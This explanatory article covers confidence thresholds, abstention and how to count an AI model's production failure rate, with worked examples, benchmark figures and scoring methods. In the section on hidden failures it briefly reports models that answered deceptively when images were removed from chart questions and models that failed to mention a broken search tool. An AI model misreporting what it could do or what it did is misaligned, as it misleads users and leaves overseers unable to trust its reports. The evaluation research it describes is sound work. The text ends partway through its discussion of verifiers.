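# Confidence thresholds and abstention rules for measuring how often a model fails in production

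## What a confidence threshold does and what it leaves uncounted

A language model will answer almost any question, sometimes wrongly. A confidence threshold holds back some of the wrong answers. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the system abstains by replying "I don't know", asking for more information or passing the query to a person. Researchers call this technique selective prediction, and they studied it in image classifiers and similar programs before applying it to language models.

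The people who run such a system also want to know how often it fails in production, meaning on real users' queries rather than on a prepared test. A response fails if it does not meet a stated criterion of correctness or acceptability for the task. Confidence scores are appealing for this count because every response gets one automatically, while human checkers can read only a small share of the traffic. But the scores detect some failures much better than others.

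### From a score to a decision

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a simple version. Qwen3-14B first writes a short answer to a factual question. A second prompt asks the same model whether that answer is correct, and the software measures how strongly the model favours "True" over "False" as its next word. A formula that the researchers fitted on 500 questions with known answers converts this measurement into a probability that the answer is correct. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise, the user sees "IDK" ("I don't know").

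With s for the score and t for the threshold, the general rule is:

- answer if s ≥ t
- abstain if s < t

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system that can abstain as a pair of functions: f produces the answers, and g outputs 1 to release an answer or 0 to withhold it. A threshold is one way to build g. It changes which answers reach the user, but not the answers themselves.

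### The four outcomes

Take an invented assistant that a company tests on 1,000 labelled queries, meaning queries for which the company already has the right answers. The threshold stands at 0.8. The assistant answers 800 queries and gets 16 of them wrong. It withholds its answer to the other 200, but the testers grade those answers too, and 120 of them turn out to be right. Every query lands in one of four cells:

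| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System answers** | Right answer (R): 784 | Wrong answer (W): 16 |
| **System abstains** | Needless abstention (L): 120 | Justified abstention (J): 80 |

Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers. The selective error rate is the share of given answers that are failures. With n for the total number of queries:

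- Coverage = (R + W) / n = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
- Selective error rate = W / (R + W) = 16 / 800 = 2%
- Needless abstentions = L / n = 120 / 1,000 = 12% of all queries
- Error rate with no threshold = (W + J) / n = (16 + 80) / 1,000 = 9.6%

"Selective error rate" is a special case of "selective risk", which can count some errors more heavily than others. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses the narrower term when each answer is either right or wrong.

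The threshold stopped 80 of the model's 96 failures but also withheld 120 of its 904 right answers. That is a good filter, yet 60% of the abstentions were needless. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than nine to one, so a small share of the right answers is still more than most of the wrong ones.

The testers could tell needless abstentions from justified ones only because the assistant had written an answer before the rule withheld it. If a model itself replies "I don't know", there is no withheld answer to grade, so test designers often label the questions instead. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention research, sorts results by whether the model ought to abstain on a given question, for instance because nobody could answer it. Under that scheme, if all 1,000 test queries have answers, all 200 abstentions count as excessive and the rate is 20%,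 not 12%. Both figures are legitimate, so a reader who sees "over-abstention" in a published table needs to know which definition it uses.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the selective error rate. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. At zero coverage, the system makes no errors but is useless, and its selective error rate is undefined because there are no answers to divide by.

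Changing the threshold trades coverage against the error rate along a curve, while a better confidence score shifts the whole curve and can improve both. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to score Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared it with the model's own True-or-False score. Over two thresholds, mean coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among the given answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. They applied both scores to the same candidate answers, so the gain came entirely from choosing better among them.

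### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the score matches the frequency of right answers. If a score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right. Ranking ability is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its values.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes calibration from ranking with an example of two answers, one wrong and one right. If both answers score 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are right, but they don't rank the right answer above the wrong one. If the wrong answer scores 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is poor, because the scores average about 0.95 and only half the answers are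 right.

If the wrong answer scores 0.9 and the right one 0.99, a threshold of 0.8 releases both, but a threshold of 0.95 releases only the right one, and a few labelled queries are enough to find this out. If both answers score 0.5, no threshold separates them.

Suppose the invented assistant gave each of its 1,000 answers a score of 0.904. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 904 of them are right. A threshold of 0.8 would release every answer, including all 96 failures, and a threshold of 0.95 would release nothing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6. An operator could calculate the overall failure rate from such scores because they are calibrated, but could not withhold the failures without also withholding the correct answers, because the scores don't rank correct answers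 above wrong ones.

The usual measure of ranking ability is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives 0.5. Yona and colleagues found that published AUCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUC of 0.71 on a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting the model's error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above.

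The invented assistant is at the favourable end of this range. Its AUC is 0.85 when calculated from its test results alone, with every score reduced to "above 0.8" or "below 0.8". Its error rate before the threshold is applied is also lower than the simulated model's, which partly explains why the threshold withholds only 13% of its right answers.

### Why accuracy alone hides failures

Most published comparisons of models report accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Under this measure, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a person's birthday that is not in its training data. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will rank above one that abstains.

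OpenAI's example compared two of its own models, both long since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short fact-seeking questions. The accuracy and error figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the models had no web access. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 48% | 26 / 48 = 54% |
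| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 99% | 75 / 99 = 76% |

Per 1,000 questions, o4-mini gave 20 more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 490 more wrong ones. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The selective error rate corrects the ranking, but it also shows that gpt-5-thinking-mini was hardly reliable. Abstaining on 52% of the questions removed many failures, yet more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. The model itself chose when to abstain and gave no answers in those cases, so the figures cannot show how many abstentions were needless. The system card's "hallucination rate" of 26% is a share of all questions, so it falls whenever a model abstains more, even if the answers it still gives are no better.

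Among current models, the most accurate is still not the best at holding back wrong answers. *All evaluations*, the results pages of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates on the same test, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The firm also publishes a net score that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, which is one of several ways to penalise errors.

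### Failures above the threshold

The invented assistant's 16 wrong answers all scored 0.8 or more, so the rule treats them the same as the 784 right answers in that range. A threshold detects only low-confidence failures, and there is good evidence that many failures do not come with low confidence.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then placed each question in a slightly different setting, for example after a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured confidence in three ways, including the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its answer, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10%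 and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold. This range is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers picked settings that provoke errors. But the thresholds were already the best available for that data, so adjusting them would not have removed the problem.

Another popular score measures how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. It assumes that an unsure model will give scattered answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of 77 questions. The strongest models made few errors, but they repeated those errors in all five samples, so an agreement score would have given them the maximum.

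On harder questions the overlap is larger. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small exploratory check that sampled ten answers to each of 48 graduate-level science questions. The top tier of Claude models reached agreement of 0.8 or more on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on 58%. At least about a third of the high-agreement answers were therefore wrong, even if every right answer was among them.

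Part of the explanation may be that many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors much rarer overall, but the errors that remain are harder to detect by checking whether the model's answers agree.

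Permission to abstain seems to have a similar effect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong responses of two open models and identified the stubborn ones, where no rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced either the right answer or an admission of doubt. Telling the models they could say "I don't know" shrank this group from 36% of wrong responses to 4%. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed an average of 34.2% of the group before the change and 50.4% of what was left after it. These averages are rough because the detectors differed widely, but the increase makes sense, since the instruction removed errors that showed some sign of doubt and left those that showed little.

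Once the invented assistant is live, its log will show 800 answers and 200 abstentions per 1,000 queries, which gives its coverage but not its failure rate. The log would look the same whether 16 or 160 of those answers were wrong. If the scores are calibrated and the 800 released answers average 0.98, one should expect about 800 × 0.02 = 16 failures. But that estimate is only as good as the calibration on live queries, which confident errors undermine. Checking it requires an audit, in which people or a trusted grader judge a sample of the answers users received.

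## Deciding what counts as a failure and what to divide by

To calculate a failure rate, auditors must decide which responses count as failures and what to divide their number by. In 2025, journalists at the German broadcaster DW graded AI assistants' answers to their news questions. DW reported significant issues in 53% of the answers, but accuracy problems in only 29%.

DW was taking part in a larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly in sourcing. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 72% of Gemini's responses misattributed something or gave no source, against 15% of Copilot's. A shop whose assistant never cites anything would get a lower failure rate than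 a newsroom from the same responses, because only the newsroom would count a missing source as a failure.

### Writing a criterion that two graders apply alike

"The answer must be accurate" sounds like a criterion, but two careful graders could still disagree about an answer that is half right or a month out of date. A workable criterion settles such cases in advance. Suppose the invented assistant works for an online shop, and a customer asks how long there is to return a laptop. The reference answer, which graders compare with the response, is "14 days from delivery". Until last month the shop allowed 30 days. The company might give its graders these rulings:

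| Response | Difficulty | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 14 days." | Partly right: omits when the period starts | Failure |
| "You have 30 days from delivery." | Outdated | Failure |
| "14 days from delivery, and we pay the postage." | Adds a claim that the shop's documents don't support | Failure |
| "I think it's 14 days from delivery, but check your order email." | Hedged, but commits to one answer | Right |
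| "It could be 14 days or 30." | Hedged, and commits to nothing | Failure |
| "Return periods vary. Our returns page has the details." | Declines without saying so | Abstention |

The shop could also reasonably pass "You have 14 days" if customers rarely ask about the starting date. Either way, the reference answer should mark which parts a response must contain, so that graders don't have to decide each time.

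Real answers are often only partly right. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that put the threshold for declaring political donations at £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for candidates. The candidates' figure was right, but the parties' figure had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. Testers can fail such an answer, pass it or put it in a separate category, as the knowledge test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis does. If ten of the invented assistant's 16 failures were half right and the testers passed them, its selective error rate would be 6 / 800 = 0.75% instead of 2%. Confidence scores that match how often answers are fully right would also be too low once half-right answers pass, so a company that changes its criterion has to check the scores' calibration again.

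The donation answer was once correct, and so was another that DW's journalists caught, which named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Reference answers also become outdated, and graders then mark correct responses as failures. It helps to record when each reference answer was last checked and to judge every response by what was true on the day the assistant gave it.

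The promise to pay the postage might be true, but it still makes sense to count it as a failure if the assistant should answer only from the company's documents. An assistant that also handles general questions needs a looser rule, such as counting a claim as a failure only if a grader with web access cannot confirm it.

Hedging is hard to score because an answer can hedge too much or too little. The BBC/EBU toolkit for judging news answers has "over-confident tone" as one of its headings, while Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* highlights the benchmark's separate "hedging rate". The rulings in the table depend on whether the customer gets one answer to act on, not on tone. A separate count of hedged answers would then show whether vagueness partly explains the assistant's low failure rate.

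"Return periods vary" contains nothing false, so a grader who looks only for errors would pass it. The log would also count it towards coverage, although the customer got no answer. A model may also produce an answer when it cannot do what the user asked. OpenAI tested for this in 2025 by removing the images from questions about charts. Its o3 model responded deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar test with a broken search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The final reply may look good on its own, so graders also need a record of the files and search results the model had.

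Refusals can also be hidden when another model answers instead. When Claude Fable 5 declined a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The older model's answers should be included when measuring the whole product, because users receive them, but not when measuring Fable 5 itself. Even when they are left out, a refusal is not the same as a wrong answer.

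To test a criterion, a company can have two graders mark the same responses separately, then rewrite the rules wherever the graders disagree. When OpenAI measured factual errors in ChatGPT-style conversations in 2025, its automatic grader and human checkers disagreed on 25% of claims, which was more than the share of claims found to be errors (between 4.5% and 12.9%). OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the humans had missed. Methods for correcting a count for a grader's known mistakes assume that everyone agrees on what a mistake is.

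### Counting claims, responses, conversations or tasks

OpenAI's study also shows how much depends on the unit, meaning the thing that passes or fails. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let its models browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, checked the factual claims in each response. The claim rate covers minor and major errors, while the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error. These are the figures OpenAI published in August 2025, for models that it has since replaced:

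| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking the two rates are almost equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, but only because two effects happen to cancel out. The response rate is raised by counting a whole response as wrong when any of its claims is, and lowered by leaving out minor errors. With 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of claims incorrect, an average response had about 7.5 claims. If errors were spread randomly across claims, 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29% of responses, would have contained at least one error, major or minor. The reported 4.8% is lower because it leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same responses.

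The unit can change which model looks better. o3's failure rate was slightly lower than GPT-4o's per claim (12.7% against 12.9%) but slightly higher per response (22.0% against 20.6%). Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but o3 made more claims per response, which gave each response more chances to go wrong.

A sensible unit to count is the one the threshold withholds. The invented assistant releases or withholds whole responses, so the company counts responses. A system that removes individual doubtful claims also needs a failure rate per claim.

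Users may care more about whether a whole conversation went well. Suppose the assistant's 800 answers came from 200 conversations with four answers each. If the 16 failures all fell in different conversations, 16 / 200 = 8% of conversations contained a failure. If they all fell in the same four conversations, only 4 / 200 = 2% did. The failure rate per answer is 2% in both cases, so you also need to know how the failures cluster to work out the rate per conversation.

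Published descriptions don't always distinguish between counting conversations and counting messages. For its simulated mental-health conversations with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it checks whether any of the model's responses violates policy, then defines the score as the share of messages that don't. A 20-message conversation with one violating message would fail that check but score 95%.

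Agents carry out work in many steps, so the natural unit is the task, and the criterion must specify how much of the task has to succeed. In its automation test, Artificial Analysis gives credit for the share of objectives an agent completes. In its legal test, a single material hallucination cancels all credit, even if the work meets every other requirement. Strict criteria produce high failure rates. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts. The other 69% are failures by that standard, though many may have missed only one or two criteria.

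### Choosing the denominator

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. The 67.2% is a share of all the questions, but for the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by the questions that the model did not get right, which include partial answers and abstentions.

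From these three percentages one can work out the rest. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 672 right answers, 238 wrong ones and 24 partial ones, and left 66 questions unanswered. The same 238 wrong answers produce three different rates, shown here beside those of the invented assistant:

| Divide wrong answers by | Claude Fable 5.1 | Invented assistant | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
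| All questions | 238 / 1,000 = 23.8% | 16 / 1,000 = 1.6% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Attempted questions | 238 / 934 = 25.5% | 16 / 800 = 2% | How often a given answer is wrong |
| Questions not answered correctly | 238 / 328 = 72.6% | 16 / 216 = 7.4% | How often the outcome is a wrong answer when it isn't a right one |

An operator who wants to know how often users get wrong answers should divide the number of wrong answers by all questions or by attempted questions. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly is useful for seeing whether a model admits ignorance, but it is a poor measure of how often users meet an error. By that measure, a model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B's rate of 8% means that it declined or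 partly answered 92% of the questions it didn't get right, but it doesn't show how many of those questions there were.

This rate can also rise when a model gets more questions right. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, got 65.4% right and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which works out at about 220 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

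The choice of questions affects all of these rates. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. On this harder version, Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 13% of the questions it attempted, ignoring partial answers, and 57% of the questions it did not get right. These figures can't be compared with Fable 5.1's, which come from the older set.

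Cleaning up a production log can change the error rate in a similar way. If 200 of the invented assistant's 800 answers were replies to greetings and thank-yous, removing them would raise the selective error rate from 2% to 16 / 600 = 2.7%. The higher figure may be more useful, but the company has to clean the log the same way every month for the rates to be comparable.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has such different hallucination rates

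In September 2026, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis published different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Artificial Analysis published a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 4.2% probably measures how often Astra misdescribes its own capabilities and has little to do with general knowledge. OpenAI lists it under alignment and says in the same announcement that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If so, the benchmark would count a model's false claim that it can send an email, but not a wrong date for a battle. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the numbers only as Astra's hallucination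 rate, which a reader could easily take to mean the share of answers that are false.

The 51% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Astra did not get right, on a test of difficult factual questions. If Astra had answered 60% of all questions correctly, for example, it would have answered about 20% incorrectly.

The system card has the closest evidence on errors in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often Astra's response contained any error and how often Astra repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. But OpenAI warns against treating the results as production rates, because it chose conversations that were especially likely to cause errors. A company that audits only the answers its customers complain about has the same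 problem, and it also misses every error that customers don't notice.

Failure rates can differ widely with the choice of queries, even when they all divide by everything the model received. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-5-thinking made a major error in 4.8% of its responses to ChatGPT-style prompts with browsing on. It answered 40% of all questions wrongly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Those questions are harder than most of what people ask ChatGPT, and the model had to answer them without web access.

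### Failures that appear only on repetition

A test that asks each question only once can miss intermittent failures. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff hand-graded the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They checked for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency from day to day, and balance on civic questions.

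Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive questions. Several answers presented old policies or figures as current. Several also stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations, which counts as a failure only if the criterion requires an answer to say where a rule applies. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

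Repeating the same questions every day adds another choice of denominator, because failures can be divided by answers or by questions. Asking 22 questions once a day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gets one question wrong on ten of those days and makes no other mistakes. It fails on 10 / 1,540 = 0.6% of answers, but on 1 / 22 = 4.5% of questions at least once. Someone who asks that question has a 10 / 70 = 14% chance of a wrong answer. A test on a single day has the same chance of catching the fault. Tests on ten separate days would catch it about 79% of the time, if one day's answer doesn't affect the next.

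Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can expose a failure even without a reference answer. If it gives two incompatible answers and the facts haven't changed in between, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it is right, since a chatbot can repeat an outdated figure every day for ten weeks. For the same reason, 70 answers to one question provide far less information about the overall failure rate than answers to 70 different questions, so a company that repeats its test queries should not count every answer as a new test.

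## Choosing a confidence score

Once the company behind the invented assistant has defined failure, it needs a score that ranks failures below correct answers. The choice depends first on how much of the model the company can access. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 scores, of which 16 need numbers from inside the model and 11 need only its text. Some commercial models provide only text. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares 16 scores, tests only the text-based ones on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 because neither model exposes the probabilities of its words.

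| Score | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | The same, or many repeated calls | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra words |
| Sample agreement | Text only | One full answer per extra sample |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | Almost none once trained |
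| Verifier | Text only | One call to a second model |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Suppose the assistant answers the question about returning a laptop with "14 days from delivery", and the four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98. There are two common ways to turn these into one score. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives both as logarithms, where L is the number of tokens:

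- Sum: log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L
- Average: the sum divided by L

Converted back from logarithms, the sum gives 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.65 and the average gives 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 would withhold the answer under the sum and release it under the average. The sum penalises long answers even when every word is right. The average can stay high when one token is doubtful and many others are safe, and here the doubtful token is the number the customer asked for.

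Token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so they miss errors the model has learned well. If its training data or the shop's old documents repeat the 30-day rule often enough, "30" will have a high probability. Token probabilities are also low for some right answers. A model asked to name one laptop under £500 might split its probability evenly among five suitable laptops, giving each 0.2.

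A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes its final response, so the answer's token probabilities show little of the earlier uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) therefore treats the answer's token probability as only a partial measure for these models.

### The probability that the answer is true

P(True) uses the same follow-up question that Terven and colleagues put to Qwen3-14B about its own answers. The score comes from the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word:

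P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. If the company doesn't have access to these probabilities, it can ask the same question in many short calls instead of one and count how often the reply is "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes this variant.

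Phalod compared P(True) with the average token probability on five small, older open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, P(True) raised the AUC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUC only from 0.593 to 0.667. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, P(True) lowered the AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.562 to 0.363, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. These models are too small to support many conclusions about current products, but the pattern is plausible. Checking an answer can reveal a mistake in working it out, but a model that answered from a misconception will probably use the same misconception when it checks.

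### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. A typical prompt, reproduced in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), includes the model's answer and asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). This works with any model that can follow the instruction.

Models' confidence scores tend to cluster at a few high values. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose either the 85% or the 95% band for more than 80% of its answers on TriviaQA. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a score of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Some models use more of the scale. On the 200 questions written for *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 spread its scores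 over the full range, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put nearly all of its scores either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Clustering is a problem because no threshold can separate answers with the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to separate them when token probabilities are available. The method averages over the digits the model might have written, weighting each by its probability. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its band, so a 9 counts as 0.95 and an 8 as 0.85. If the next digit is a 9 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92.

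Stated confidence may also be a better measure of whether a model will choose to give an answer than of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then separately asked them either to give the answer to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. If a model states high confidence in a wrong answer, it would therefore probably also give that answer to the user if the company let it choose.

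The wording of a prompt affects the confidence scores, yet most tests use a single prompt, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). A company that rewrites its prompt should test its threshold again. Software can also fail to find the score in a reply. In Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), the software found no score in 980 of gpt-oss-120b's 1,500 answers and recorded 50 for each. The first version of the study reported an AUC of 0.530 for that model, compared with 0.800 without those 980 scores.

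### Agreement among repeated samples

An agreement score needs some randomness in the model's choice of words, or repeated attempts would come out nearly the same. Suppose five attempts at the laptop question produce:

1. "14 days from delivery."
2. "Two weeks after it arrives."
3. "You have 14 days once it's delivered."
4. "30 days from delivery."
5. "14 days from purchase."

The five answers are all worded differently, but semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and a second model usually has to judge whether they do. The first three answers form one group and the other two each form their own, so the groups hold 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the samples.

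The simple agreement score is the share in the largest group, 3/5 = 0.6. Semantic entropy uses all the groups, with p for each group's share:

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

H is 0 when all five answers agree and ln 5 = 1.61 when they all differ. One confidence score based on H is 1 − H / ln 5, which is 0.41 here. If the fifth answer had also been "30 days from delivery", simple agreement would still be 0.6, but H would fall to 0.67 and the confidence score would rise to 0.58. That rise is not clearly desirable, because a second answer that uses last month's rule is hardly a reason to trust the most common answer more. Some versions weight each group by the model's token probabilities instead of counting samples. For code, it makes more sense to run the programs and compare what they do.

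If all five answers are "30 days from delivery", H is 0 and the false answer gets the highest possible score, the same problem as on the law-school test. Agreement also penalises questions with several right answers, because recommendations of five different suitable laptops count as disagreement. Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one, which matters most for reasoning models, where each sample includes a full chain of reasoning.

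### Classifiers trained on activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A small program can learn which patterns in these numbers go with right answers. The common version, set out in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), is:

p(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations from one layer, w holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the classifier, the company fits w and b to answers already labeled right or wrong.

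The method can work before the model has written anything. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 1,600 right. The classifier used the activations at the last token of the question and reached an AUC of 0.93. A system with such a score could abstain without generating an answer.

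Results are weaker on less uniform questions. Kumaran's classifier for Gemma 4 31B reached about 0.66 on factual questions, about the same as a combination of stated confidence and token probability. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a classifier predicted which of 135 groups of questions would expose a model's reliance on physics shortcuts. Its AUC was about 0.76, against 0.727 for a low-compute score based on the spread of the model's output probabilities. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the classifier may not be better.

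The classifier needs labelled answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used older models, features of the activations computed without labels reached an AUC of at most 0.62, while trained classifiers reached between 0.76 and 0.89. The classifier may also fail on kinds of error that were rare in its training set, and if the shop labelled the training answers before it changed its returns policy, it will have learned to score "30 days" as correct. The classifier usually has to be retrained for each new version of the underlying model.

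### A separate verifier

A verifier is a second model that reads the question, the answer and any relevant documents, then returns a score, which may be a P(True) or a stated number. A verifier that is given the returns policy has a good chance of catching the promise to pay the postage, which the assistant's own token probabilities might not reveal.

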